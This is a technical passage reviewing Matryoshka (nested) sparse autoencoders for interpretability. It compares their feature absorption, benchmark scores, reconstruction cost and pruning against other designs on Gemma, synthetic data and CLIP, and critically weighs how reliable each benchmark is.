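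*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports a stricter score, which counts a token only if all the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the direction. The stricter score better matches the test Bussmann and colleagues describe, in which the letter's latents fail to activate. The choice of score probably doesn't affect the ranking, since Karvonen and colleagues also found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs.

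A bigger concern is that every concept in the test concerns spelling. A first letter is a common feature, and the words whose latents absorb it are individually rare. The latent for S is therefore probably among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" in a later group, and the nested loss works best when the two are separated this way. The reduction in absorption may well be smaller for related but rare features in the same group. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the test to families of concepts, but uses it on GPT-2 to compare its own design with SAEs whose latents each have a single direction.

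A low score also doesn't show that a latent matches the model's feature. Suppose the main S latent has the direction $0.6\,\mathbf{p} + 0.8\,\mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{q}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}$ and unrelated to spelling. If the latent fires strongly enough to supply all 10 units of $\mathbf{p}$, the absorption score is zero, even though most of what the latent adds to the reconstruction is along $\mathbf{q}$. Firing on words that start with other letters doesn't raise the score either, because the test covers only words that start with S.

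### Similarity between decoder directions

A latent that has absorbed a general feature includes that feature's direction, so absorption and composition should make decoder directions more alike. Bussmann and colleagues measured the highest cosine similarity between each latent and any other in the same SAE, then averaged these values. The average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for the other designs.

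They also trained meta-SAEs in a separate experiment on a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32. For comparison, they trained five BatchTopK SAEs, each matching one of the Matryoshka prefixes in size and L0. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE whose directions it decomposed, and used an average of four latents per direction. For the full dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK directions. The share rose with dictionary size for BatchTopK and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka.

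Both results fit the claim that Matryoshka latents merge fewer concepts. They are weaker evidence than the absorption score, because directions can also be similar when the model itself stores related concepts close together.

### Detecting and removing concepts

The other SAEBench tests measure whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, or to remove it without damaging others.

Sparse probing tests how well a single latent detects a concept. For each of 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French, the test averages each latent's activations over the text. It then picks the latent whose average differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs scored best at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0. But Karvonen and colleagues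 found that all the designs scored within a narrow range, and that ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best overall.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether one concept can be removed from a classifier that has confused it with another. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely partly on gender. They then zero the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

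$$\frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased classifier} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions. If zeroing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.18. A high score means each profession has its own latents.

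Matryoshka SAEs beat all six alternatives on both SCR and TPP in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison. Karvonen and colleagues also found them best on RAVEL, which tests, for example, whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the city's language as French.

Interpretability scores did not separate the designs as clearly. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 1,000 latents, then predicted which of 14 text passages would activate it. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had similar scores, and both beat many other designs. Ten of the 14 passages are random text, so answering "no" every time would score about 71%, which leaves little room for scores to differ.

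### How reliable the benchmark is

In the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of SAEBench's eight tests. This is not an independent replication, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the Matryoshka SAE paper by Bussmann and colleagues, which took its six rival SAEs from SAEBench's collection. David Chanin, the lead author of the original absorption paper, helped write SAEBench's version of the absorption test.

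Chanin has since audited most of the other tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each of them five times on the same *Gemma Scope* SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. From the spread he estimated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is likely to be real:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
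|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The second row shows results from a newer version of sparse probing that uses many more datasets. Chanin found this version the most reliable of the tests. On the original version, a lead of 0.02 could easily be noise.

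SCR and TPP are noisy, but a more serious problem is that their scores can fail to reflect how good an SAE is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared each SAE's scores with how closely its decoder directions matched the true ones. When 10 latents were removed, SCR scores tended to rise with the quality of the match (rank correlation 0.65), but with 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score worse (−0.64). Even with 10 removed, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with 10 latents removed had almost no relationship to the quality of the match. On Gemma, with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training continued. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

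Two of the Matryoshka SAE's clearest wins, on SCR and TPP, are therefore on tests that may not measure quality. The SCR result is still some evidence, because SAEBench's main figures remove 20 latents and the correlation in Chanin's main artificial dataset was still positive with 20 removed. The TPP result should count for little. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it is meant to diagnose one specific fault, not measure overall quality. Its noise level is therefore less well known, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.05 against 0.49.

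### Dictionary size and the number of prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 4,000 and 16,000 latents. Averaged over L0s of 40, 80 and 160, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores improved or stayed level on almost every test as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption worsened with size in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores generally rose with size for Matryoshka SAEs and fell for most other designs. ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though their scores were the lowest of any design.

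Every SAE in these comparisons was trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones may have been further from convergence. Neither paper tested a Matryoshka SAE with more than 65,536 latents, so they provide no evidence that a nested loss works above that width, where it would be most useful. Karvonen and colleagues tested the *Gemma Scope* SAEs at up to a million latents, on two models, and found that absorption, SCR and TPP all got worse with width.

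Bussmann and colleagues trained several variants on 200 million tokens, and those with different numbers of prefixes give some evidence that the nesting itself causes the improvement. An SAE with three prefixes instead of five recovered more of the downstream loss but had more absorption and did worse on SCR. One with ten prefixes had slightly less absorption but clearly worse downstream loss and interpretability scores. Another variant kept the errors of the larger prefixes from changing the latents in the smaller ones. It had less absorption at low L0 but was worse at sparse probing, SCR and recovering the loss.

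Small differences between Matryoshka variants are hard to measure, as Chanin also found in his audit. He trained four variants that differed only in how many random prefix lengths they used per step, with three random seeds for each. On several tests, including SCR with 5 or 10 latents removed, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. By contrast, rankings of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs were broadly consistent across tests. The benchmark can therefore support a broad claim that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs differ, but it is poorly suited to choosing the number of prefixes.

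### Chess, Othello and high L0

Researchers have no ground-truth list of the features in a language model, but for board games they can approximate one by listing the facts about a position that a model ought to track. Bussmann and colleagues tested their SAEs on models trained only on chess and Othello games. One score measured how well the latents matched a list of predefined board features, and the other measured how well the latents could be used to reconstruct the board.

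Matryoshka SAEs did about as well on both as ReLU, Gated, P-Annealing and TopK SAEs at L0s up to 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the drop at high L0 may occur because the chess model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents use a large share of its capacity. This doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at low L0. Perhaps that is because facts about a board, such as which piece stands on which square, are less nested than concepts in language, so there is less absorption to prevent.

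The results on language models also depend on L0 and on the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs at an L0 above 200, and that their advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B. They attribute this loss to the smaller model's poorer handling of concepts such as professions and spelling, which would make the tests less meaningful. That is plausible, but it means the main results depend heavily on one layer of one model.

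### Comparisons with newer designs

Researchers who propose competing designs often train their own Matryoshka SAEs as a baseline, and have little reason to favour that baseline. *C2R* (2026) adds a consistency penalty to BatchTopK and uses SAEBench, at L0s from 60 to 120, to compare the result with TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE, a 2025 design that penalises latents for having similar decoder directions. *C2R* claims the lowest absorption and splitting only among methods with good reconstruction, and it excludes Matryoshka SAEs from that group. This suggests that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than both the new method and OrtSAE, but noticeably worse reconstruction.

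*Tree SAE* explicitly builds parent and child latents into its design and reports that both it and Matryoshka SAEs beat TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the Matryoshka design and reuses a core of latents from earlier training runs, freezing their encoder directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, the resulting SAE matched or beat the plain Matryoshka SAE on several tests, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but its interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0s. The main comparison is slightly uneven because the core latents are exempt from the limit on active latents, though versions without the exemption showed similar trends.

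These papers make it less likely that the drop in absorption occurs only with the original training code. But they mostly use the same first-letter test, so their results also depend on spelling.

### Artificial data with known features

Artificial data can show whether latents match the true features, which the absorption score cannot. The toy tree in the Matryoshka paper had 20 features and a latent for each. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it. These SAEs have far fewer latents than the data has features, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on language models.

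Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, with four children per parent. A child can occur only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. Some features occur far more often than others, and features also have weak correlations beyond those from the trees. An input contains 34 features on average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two main scores for how well an SAE recovers the features:

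- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one, so that their directions match as closely as possible overall, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Absorption lowers it, because a child latent's direction then includes part of its parent's.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it. Absorption lowers this too, because the parent latent misses some of the inputs that contain its feature.

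They trained five designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five runs at each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC scores despite explaining relatively little of the variance. Their scores dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents had died. In Chanin's later audit on the same data, 35 trained SAEs of these five designs had MCC scores from 0.56 to 0.79, so even the best was well short of 1, the score for a perfect match between latents and true features.

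This is the best evidence that Matryoshka latents match real features more closely than ordinary ones, rather than just scoring well on spelling tests. Its strength depends on how closely the data resemble a language model's activations. Every feature in the dataset is a single direction, and two-thirds of them belong to strict trees, which nested losses are meant to preserve. If concepts in a language model form looser hierarchies, Matryoshka SAEs' advantage could be smaller. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails on such favourable data is very unlikely to work on a real model, though success doesn't guarantee that it will. They also note that the results show the same pattern as on Gemma, where Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately but have better latents.

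## The cost in reconstruction and training time

A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well than an ordinary SAE with the same L0, and it takes longer to train. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured 70% of variance explained for the Matryoshka SAE and 72% for a BatchTopK SAE. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

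Nabeshima found that on the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE often had about the same FVU as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. At that ratio, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents would reconstruct about as well as an ordinary one with 10,000.

The Matryoshka design affects the language model's predictions less than it affects reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues found downstream loss comparable to that of other designs, especially at larger L0s. They suggest that Matryoshka latents better capture the representations the model uses. This is possible because squared error weights every direction equally, while the model's predictions depend on some directions more than others. But at a high L0 every design recovers nearly all of the loss, which would shrink the gap regardless of what the latents represent.

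*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* concludes that nesting worsened squared error much more than downstream loss. In a comment on that post, Nabeshima read the same results as showing that squared error worsened less. The two measures have different scales, so which one worsened more depends on how one compares them.

### Why removing absorption costs reconstruction

Absorption saves one active latent whenever a parent feature and its child occur together. Without it, the parent's latent is also active, and because L0 is fixed, it takes the place of a latent that could have represented something else.

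The absorption paper's toy dataset of 12 features gives a sense of how much worse reconstruction gets when an SAE learns the correct features. An average of 2.14 features are active at a time, but the SAE may use only two latents. If every feature has strength 1 and its own perpendicular direction, an SAE with one perfect latent per feature must leave out about 6.5% of the activations' total squared length. An SAE that absorbs the parent feature can reconstruct everything, so it scores better than the SAE with the correct features.

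Nesting also worsens reconstruction in a second way. Early latents have to work without the later ones, so their directions are a compromise between what works best for small prefixes and what works best for large ones. The gap of two percentage points on Gemma combines both effects, and a comparison with BatchTopK cannot separate them.

### Whether variance explained is a fair yardstick

If features form hierarchies, a correct dictionary needs a higher L0 than one that absorbs parent features into their children. Nabeshima therefore argued that reconstruction at a fixed L0 is the wrong measure. Gao and colleagues had already written that the purpose of SAEs is to find useful features, not to get the best reconstruction for a given sparsity.

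High variance explained is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Accepting a Matryoshka SAE's worse reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee better latents. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, however, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best while explaining relatively little variance.

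Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly each one fires. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

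For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits at the same precision. If a dictionary had one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one latent would fire, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993 for this case, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The measure therefore penalises dictionaries that become sparse only by becoming enormous. These comparisons are slightly uneven because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect.

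Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Wide, very sparse SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and narrow, dense ones learned small fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Composition can also increase description length. In the earlier example of red and triangles, adding a "red triangle" latent lowers L0 slightly, but it raises the average number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.94 to 0.95. The extra latent shortens the description only if red and triangles occur together often enough.

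Absorption is harder to rule out. Take the parent feature that is present in 25% of inputs and its child, present in 5%. The costs of specifying which latents are active are:

| | Separate latents | Parent absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Bits, coding each latent independently | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Bits, coding the child only when the parent is active | 0.99 | does not apply |

Independent coding still favours absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a hierarchical code can save bits, because the sender doesn't have to mention the child when the parent is inactive. With that code, separate latents need 0.99 bits, slightly fewer than absorbed latents coded independently. However, absorbed latents would also need 0.99 bits if the code used the fact that they never fire together. If each strength takes 7 bits to send, separate latents need another 0.35 bits on average,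 so absorption has the advantage again.

The simpler formula doesn't help Matryoshka SAEs either, because it ranks SAEs with the same dictionary size and precision in the same order as L0. Description length is better than L0 for comparing dictionaries of different sizes, but it favours a nested dictionary only if the code uses the hierarchy.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs by description length with block-sparse ones, whose latents fire in fixed groups. An ordinary SAE can activate any combination of latents, which gives it an advantage when both have the same reconstruction budget. The paper instead estimates how much error a task can tolerate, then counts the bits each design needs to reach that level. Groups of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions. This kind of comparison would also suit Matryoshka SAEs, which are more constrained than ordinary ones,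 but Bussmann and colleagues do not report description lengths.

### Prefixes against separately trained SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is meant to replace a range of dictionaries, so its prefixes should be compared with SAEs of the same sizes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* makes this comparison on about 524,000 tokens. It tests the Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, whose prefixes double in length from 2,304, against the five matched BatchTopK SAEs from the meta-SAE comparison.

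The BatchTopK SAEs explained more variance. The gap in downstream loss narrowed as the prefixes grew, and the loss was similar at the largest sizes. A small prefix is therefore usable on its own, but someone who needs only a small dictionary would get better reconstruction by training one separately.

Nesting saves a modest amount of compute. Training all five BatchTopK SAEs on the same number of tokens takes 1.94 times the compute of training the largest alone, while a nested run takes about 1.5 times. If the smaller SAEs need fewer tokens, training all five also takes only about 1.5 times, and nesting saves almost nothing.

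The extra training time may be reducible. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) measured about 25% more time per step with three prefixes, using nested SAEs they had developed independently. The encoder has to compute every latent's activation, while an efficient decoder adds up only the active ones, so encoding once and decoding several times adds fairly little time. Peter and Søgaard's code still repeated part of the decoding for each prefix, and they expect a better implementation to be noticeably faster.

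### Variants of the nested loss

Besides the variants with stopped gradients and with three or ten groups, Bussmann and colleagues tested other loss weights and random prefix lengths, also on 200 million tokens. Compared with the standard version, which has five fixed prefixes and equal weights, the results were:

| Change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weights proportional to group size | Downstream loss | Absorption, SCR |
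| Stopped gradients | Absorption at low L0 | Loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR |
| Three groups | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten groups | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, interpretability scores |
| Random prefix lengths | No clear gain | SCR and sparse probing, slightly |

Weighting each error by the share of the dictionary that its group adds moves the design towards an ordinary SAE. A latent in the first group then has a total weight of 1 and one in the last group about 0.53, so the first counts less than twice as much as the last, instead of five times as much. The weighted SAE had about the same downstream loss as BatchTopK, but it reduced absorption less than the unweighted version did.

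Bussmann and colleagues kept equal weights, arguing that the gap in downstream loss disappears with more training, a larger L0 and a larger dictionary. This argument is weaker for very sparse SAEs, which need a small L0. Later work on feature hedging tunes the weights to limit distortion in the early latents rather than to close this gap.

Normally, the errors of larger prefixes also train the early latents, which learn to work with the later ones as a result. With stopped gradients, each group learns only to correct the error left by earlier groups, without changing those groups. Nabeshima had tried something similar and found that later latents became much less interpretable. A milder version, which only weakened the influence of larger prefixes on early latents, seemed to have the same problem, and Nabeshima could not explain it.

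The number of groups also determines the size of the first prefix. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the first prefix has 8,192 latents with three groups, 2,048 with five and 384 with ten. The nested loss does not discourage absorption when a parent and child are in the same group, which is more likely when the first group is large. Using ten groups makes this less likely, but the early latents then have to reconstruct activations with few other latents. Bussmann and colleagues consider five groups a reasonable balance and do not think the exact number is critical.

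The evidence on random prefixes is less settled. Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed prefixes only in dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, although they had found larger differences between variants at 65,536. Peter and Søgaard got better results with lengths drawn uniformly at random up to the full dictionary size. Their shortest fixed prefix had 16,384 latents, so the improvement may have come from the shorter prefixes that only the random version trained.

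None of these variants improved both reconstruction and absorption.

### Pruning an ordinary SAE

An ordinary SAE can also provide dictionaries of several sizes without nested training. Reordering its latents does not change the reconstruction, so one can sort them by importance after training and keep only the first few thousand. Peter and Søgaard call a dictionary a progressive coder if it still works when shortened this way.

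Ranking latents by average squared activation gave better reconstructions than ranking them by firing frequency. This can work because latents vary widely in importance. In the middle of the ranking, average squared activation falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank or somewhat faster, and it falls even more steeply among the least important latents.

Peter and Søgaard compared pruning with nested training on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 65,536 latents on 50 million tokens. When they shortened a dictionary, they reduced $K$ in proportion, so an SAE with 256 active latents had 64 after being cut to a quarter of its size.

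The nested SAEs had lower FVU than the pruned ones at every length tested, and recovered more of the downstream loss. They also preserved the distances between activations better, so tokens with similar activations tended to have similar reconstructions. At full size, nested and ordinary SAEs had similar FVU and downstream loss.

Pruning did surprisingly well given that it needs no extra training. When cut to 16,384 latents, both the nested and the ordinary 65,536-latent SAEs beat an ordinary SAE trained at that size. The smaller SAE could in principle learn the same latents, so this may mean that 50 million tokens were too few for it to converge. Pruning worked less well when it removed most of the dictionary. A sorted SAE pruned from 32,768 latents to 16,384 beat both of the SAEs pruned from 65,536. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, since once a general latent has split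 into several, keeping one or two of them does not restore the original.

Peter and Søgaard tested interpretability by having Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activations on other text. Nested latents scored about as well as those in *Gemma Scope* but worse than those in the ordinary TopK SAE. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.74 for the first 16,384 nested latents and 0.57 for the whole dictionary. Nested SAEs also did slightly worse on a second test, in which the model judged whether highlighted words in a sentence activated a latent.

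Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found a weaker version of this pattern on Gemma in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Early groups scored slightly higher than the matched BatchTopK SAEs and later groups slightly lower, but all the scores were between 0.84 and 0.88 and the differences could be noise. Bussmann et al. suggest that later latents may be harder to explain because they have to work together with the early ones.

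Pruning does not change the ordinary latents it keeps, so their faults remain. Peter and Søgaard did not measure absorption, but sorting the latents cannot make a "starts with S" latent fire on "short" if it didn't before. If pruning also removes the "short" latent, the shortened dictionary loses the S information that latent supplied.

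## Hierarchical sparse autoencoders for CLIP and other vision models, 2025 to 2026

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors in the same space. Training moves each image close to its own caption and away from the others, so a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a photo of a dog". Image search engines compare these vectors, and many chatbots that accept pictures use CLIP to process them.

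Vision models are a useful test for hierarchical SAEs because people have already sorted animals, plants and objects into hierarchies. Every species belongs to a family, an order and a class, and some large photo collections include these labels. Researchers can therefore compare an SAE's supposed hierarchy with an independent one.

### Nesting by the number of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a Matryoshka SAE for CLIP independently of the work on language models. Their SAE computes every latent's activation once, as usual. It then applies the TopK rule several times, with a larger $k$ each time, and reconstructs the input from each result:

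$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{(i)} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \in T_i(\mathbf{x})} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{(i)}\|_2^2$$

Here $T_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of the $k_i$ latents most active on the input $\mathbf{x}$. Each $k_i$ is twice the previous one, capped at the dictionary size. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all 1 or, in the "reverse" version, fall from $h$ at the smallest $k$ to 1 at the largest. With eight levels from 64 to 6,144, a latent among an image's 64 strongest affects all eight errors, whose reverse weights sum to 36. A latent outside the strongest 4,096 affects only the last error, which has a weight of 1.

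In the prefix loss, a latent's position in the dictionary determines which errors it affects, whereas in Zaigrajew and colleagues' loss this depends on how strongly the latent activates on the current image. A "dog" latent might rank second on a portrait of a dog and three-hundredth on a street scene with a dog in the distance. Latents in this loss therefore have no fixed level, and renumbering them leaves the loss unchanged. Nesting by $k$ gives a dictionary that works at several levels of sparsity, rather than at several sizes as with prefix nesting.

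"Hierarchical" here means that the few strongest latents describe an image coarsely and weaker ones add detail. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the strongest latents to represent high-level concepts, but the loss doesn't require this. For example, a "Dalmatian" latent could easily fire more strongly than an "animal" latent on a close-up of a Dalmatian.

Nesting by $k$ also lacks the prefix loss's direct protection against absorption. When levels are nested by $k$, the loss does not penalize an inactive parent latent, and neither does the alternative loss that a reader proposed to Bussmann. In the earlier two-feature example, with levels $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, absorption therefore gives a lower total error than separate latents. Absorption has less of an advantage at larger $k$, because it does not reduce the error when the SAE has enough active latents for every feature in the image.

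### Reconstruction, sparsity and alignment

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP embeddings of captioned web images and tested them on ImageNet. Each embedding has 768 numbers, and the table gives results for the smallest dictionary for embeddings of this size, which has 6,144 latents. Alignment measures how well images that are neighbours in CLIP's space remain neighbours when compared by their latent activations, and higher is better.

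| SAE | Active latents per image | FVU | Alignment | Dead latents in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty | 490 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0 |
| ReLU, weak penalty | 2,160 | 0.004 | 0.781 | 0 |
| TopK, trained at 64 | 310 | 0.172 | 0.762 | 335 |
| TopK, trained at 256 | 610 | 0.011 | 0.874 | 296 |
| Nested $k$, reverse weights | 1,050 | 0.007 | 0.809 | 4 |
| Nested $k$, equal weights | 1,550 | 0.002 | 0.848 | 22 |

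Zaigrajew and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of latents at zero, and conclude that their SAEs offer the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with an FVU below 0.1 at about 80% sparsity. But at 80% sparsity, more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents are still active, which exceeds the embedding's 768 dimensions. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reconstruct such an embedding exactly if their coefficients can be negative, so near-perfect reconstruction with this many active latents is weak evidence that the latents are good. The TopK SAE trained with k = 256 has slightly more error than the nested SAEs, but it uses far fewer latents and has the best alignment score.

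The TopK rows are also unusual because Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the TopK rule at test time, so every latent with a positive activation fired. An SAE trained to use 64 latents used about 310, and training had not made the extra ones useful.

The clearer advantages of nesting by $k$ are flexibility across sparsity levels and few dead latents. In one test, Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only each image's strongest latents and gradually increased the number kept. TopK SAEs stopped improving soon after that number passed the $k$ they were trained with. The nested SAEs did slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained with $k = 32$ when very few latents were active, but soon overtook it and kept improving. They were also the only design that consistently improved in both reconstruction and sparsity as the dictionary grew.

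### Named concepts, image search and bias

Because CLIP embeds words and images in the same space, one can easily name a latent by comparing its decoder direction with CLIP's vectors for a list of words and picking the closest. Zaigrajew and colleagues validated more than 120 concepts this way, including "ireland", "germany" and "trio", whose latent fires on groups of three. Their dictionaries had at least 4,096 latents, so most have no validated name. The researchers acknowledge that some latents may represent things too complex for a one-word label.

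Researchers can use named latents to explain and alter image search results. For a photograph of an Irish police vehicle, the two nearest images showed another Irish police vehicle and a British one, and all three images shared many of their strongest latents. Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the "germany" latent from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30, and converted the result back to a CLIP vector. The original image was still the closest match, but the second closest was now a German police vehicle. The edited vector moved further from the original as the latent increased, so strong edits distort the rest of the image's content.

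They looked for bias in a classifier that predicts a celebrity's gender from a CLIP vector. Raising the "bearded" or "glasses" latent pushed its prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female. A statistical analysis of the dataset found the same associations, though the one for glasses was modest. These applications need latents with clear meanings but do not use the nesting, so an ordinary SAE with equally clear latents could work just as well.

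### Nested prefixes on CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compares BatchTopK SAEs with and without prefix nesting on CLIP. The nested SAEs had four groups and an L0 of about 20, far sparser than those of Zaigrajew and colleagues.

They introduced a monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. If $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, the score is the weighted average

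$$\frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The similarity comes from a separate image model, usually DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Suppose a latent fires at 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score, which is the weighted average similarity, is 0.5.

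To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

The results for CLIP's last layer show a benefit that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Each cell gives BatchTopK first and the Matryoshka SAE second:

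| Latents | Best latent's score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 70.1% / 66.8% |
| 3,072 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 77.1% / 74.1% |
| 12,288 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 78.6% / 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 79.1% / 78.2% |

The two designs differ most in the score of their single best latent out of hundreds or thousands. Their average scores are close, and nearly identical when similarity is measured with a different CLIP model. Both designs score well above CLIP's own neurons, which score about 0.01, so most of the benefit comes from using an SAE of either design.

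The score also fits poorly with the purpose of nesting. A latent for "animal" should fire on images of fish, birds and horses, which are less alike than images of koalas. A good general latent therefore gets a low score, and a dictionary could raise its average by replacing general latents with specific ones.

### Comparing levels with the tree of species

Pach and colleagues also tested the order of the levels on iNaturalist, a set of photographs labelled by species. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 1,536 latents and chose prefix lengths to mirror the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly. For every pair of these images, they measured the depth of the two species' nearest common ancestor in the taxonomic tree, from 1 for a kingdom to 5 for a family.

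| Latents in the group | Average depth of common ancestor | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 4 to 16 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 17 to 69 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 70 to 359 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 360 to 1,536 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The depths span little more than one rank, whereas they would run from about 1 to 5 if the groups matched the ranks that inspired their sizes. The later groups are more specific than the early ones, which supports a loose ordering from general to specific. However, the first group is more specific than the second, although an average over three latents is unreliable. An abstract on the research group's institute page says the hierarchies "align well with expert-defined structures", but the numbers do not support so strong a claim, and the full paper's abstract omits it.

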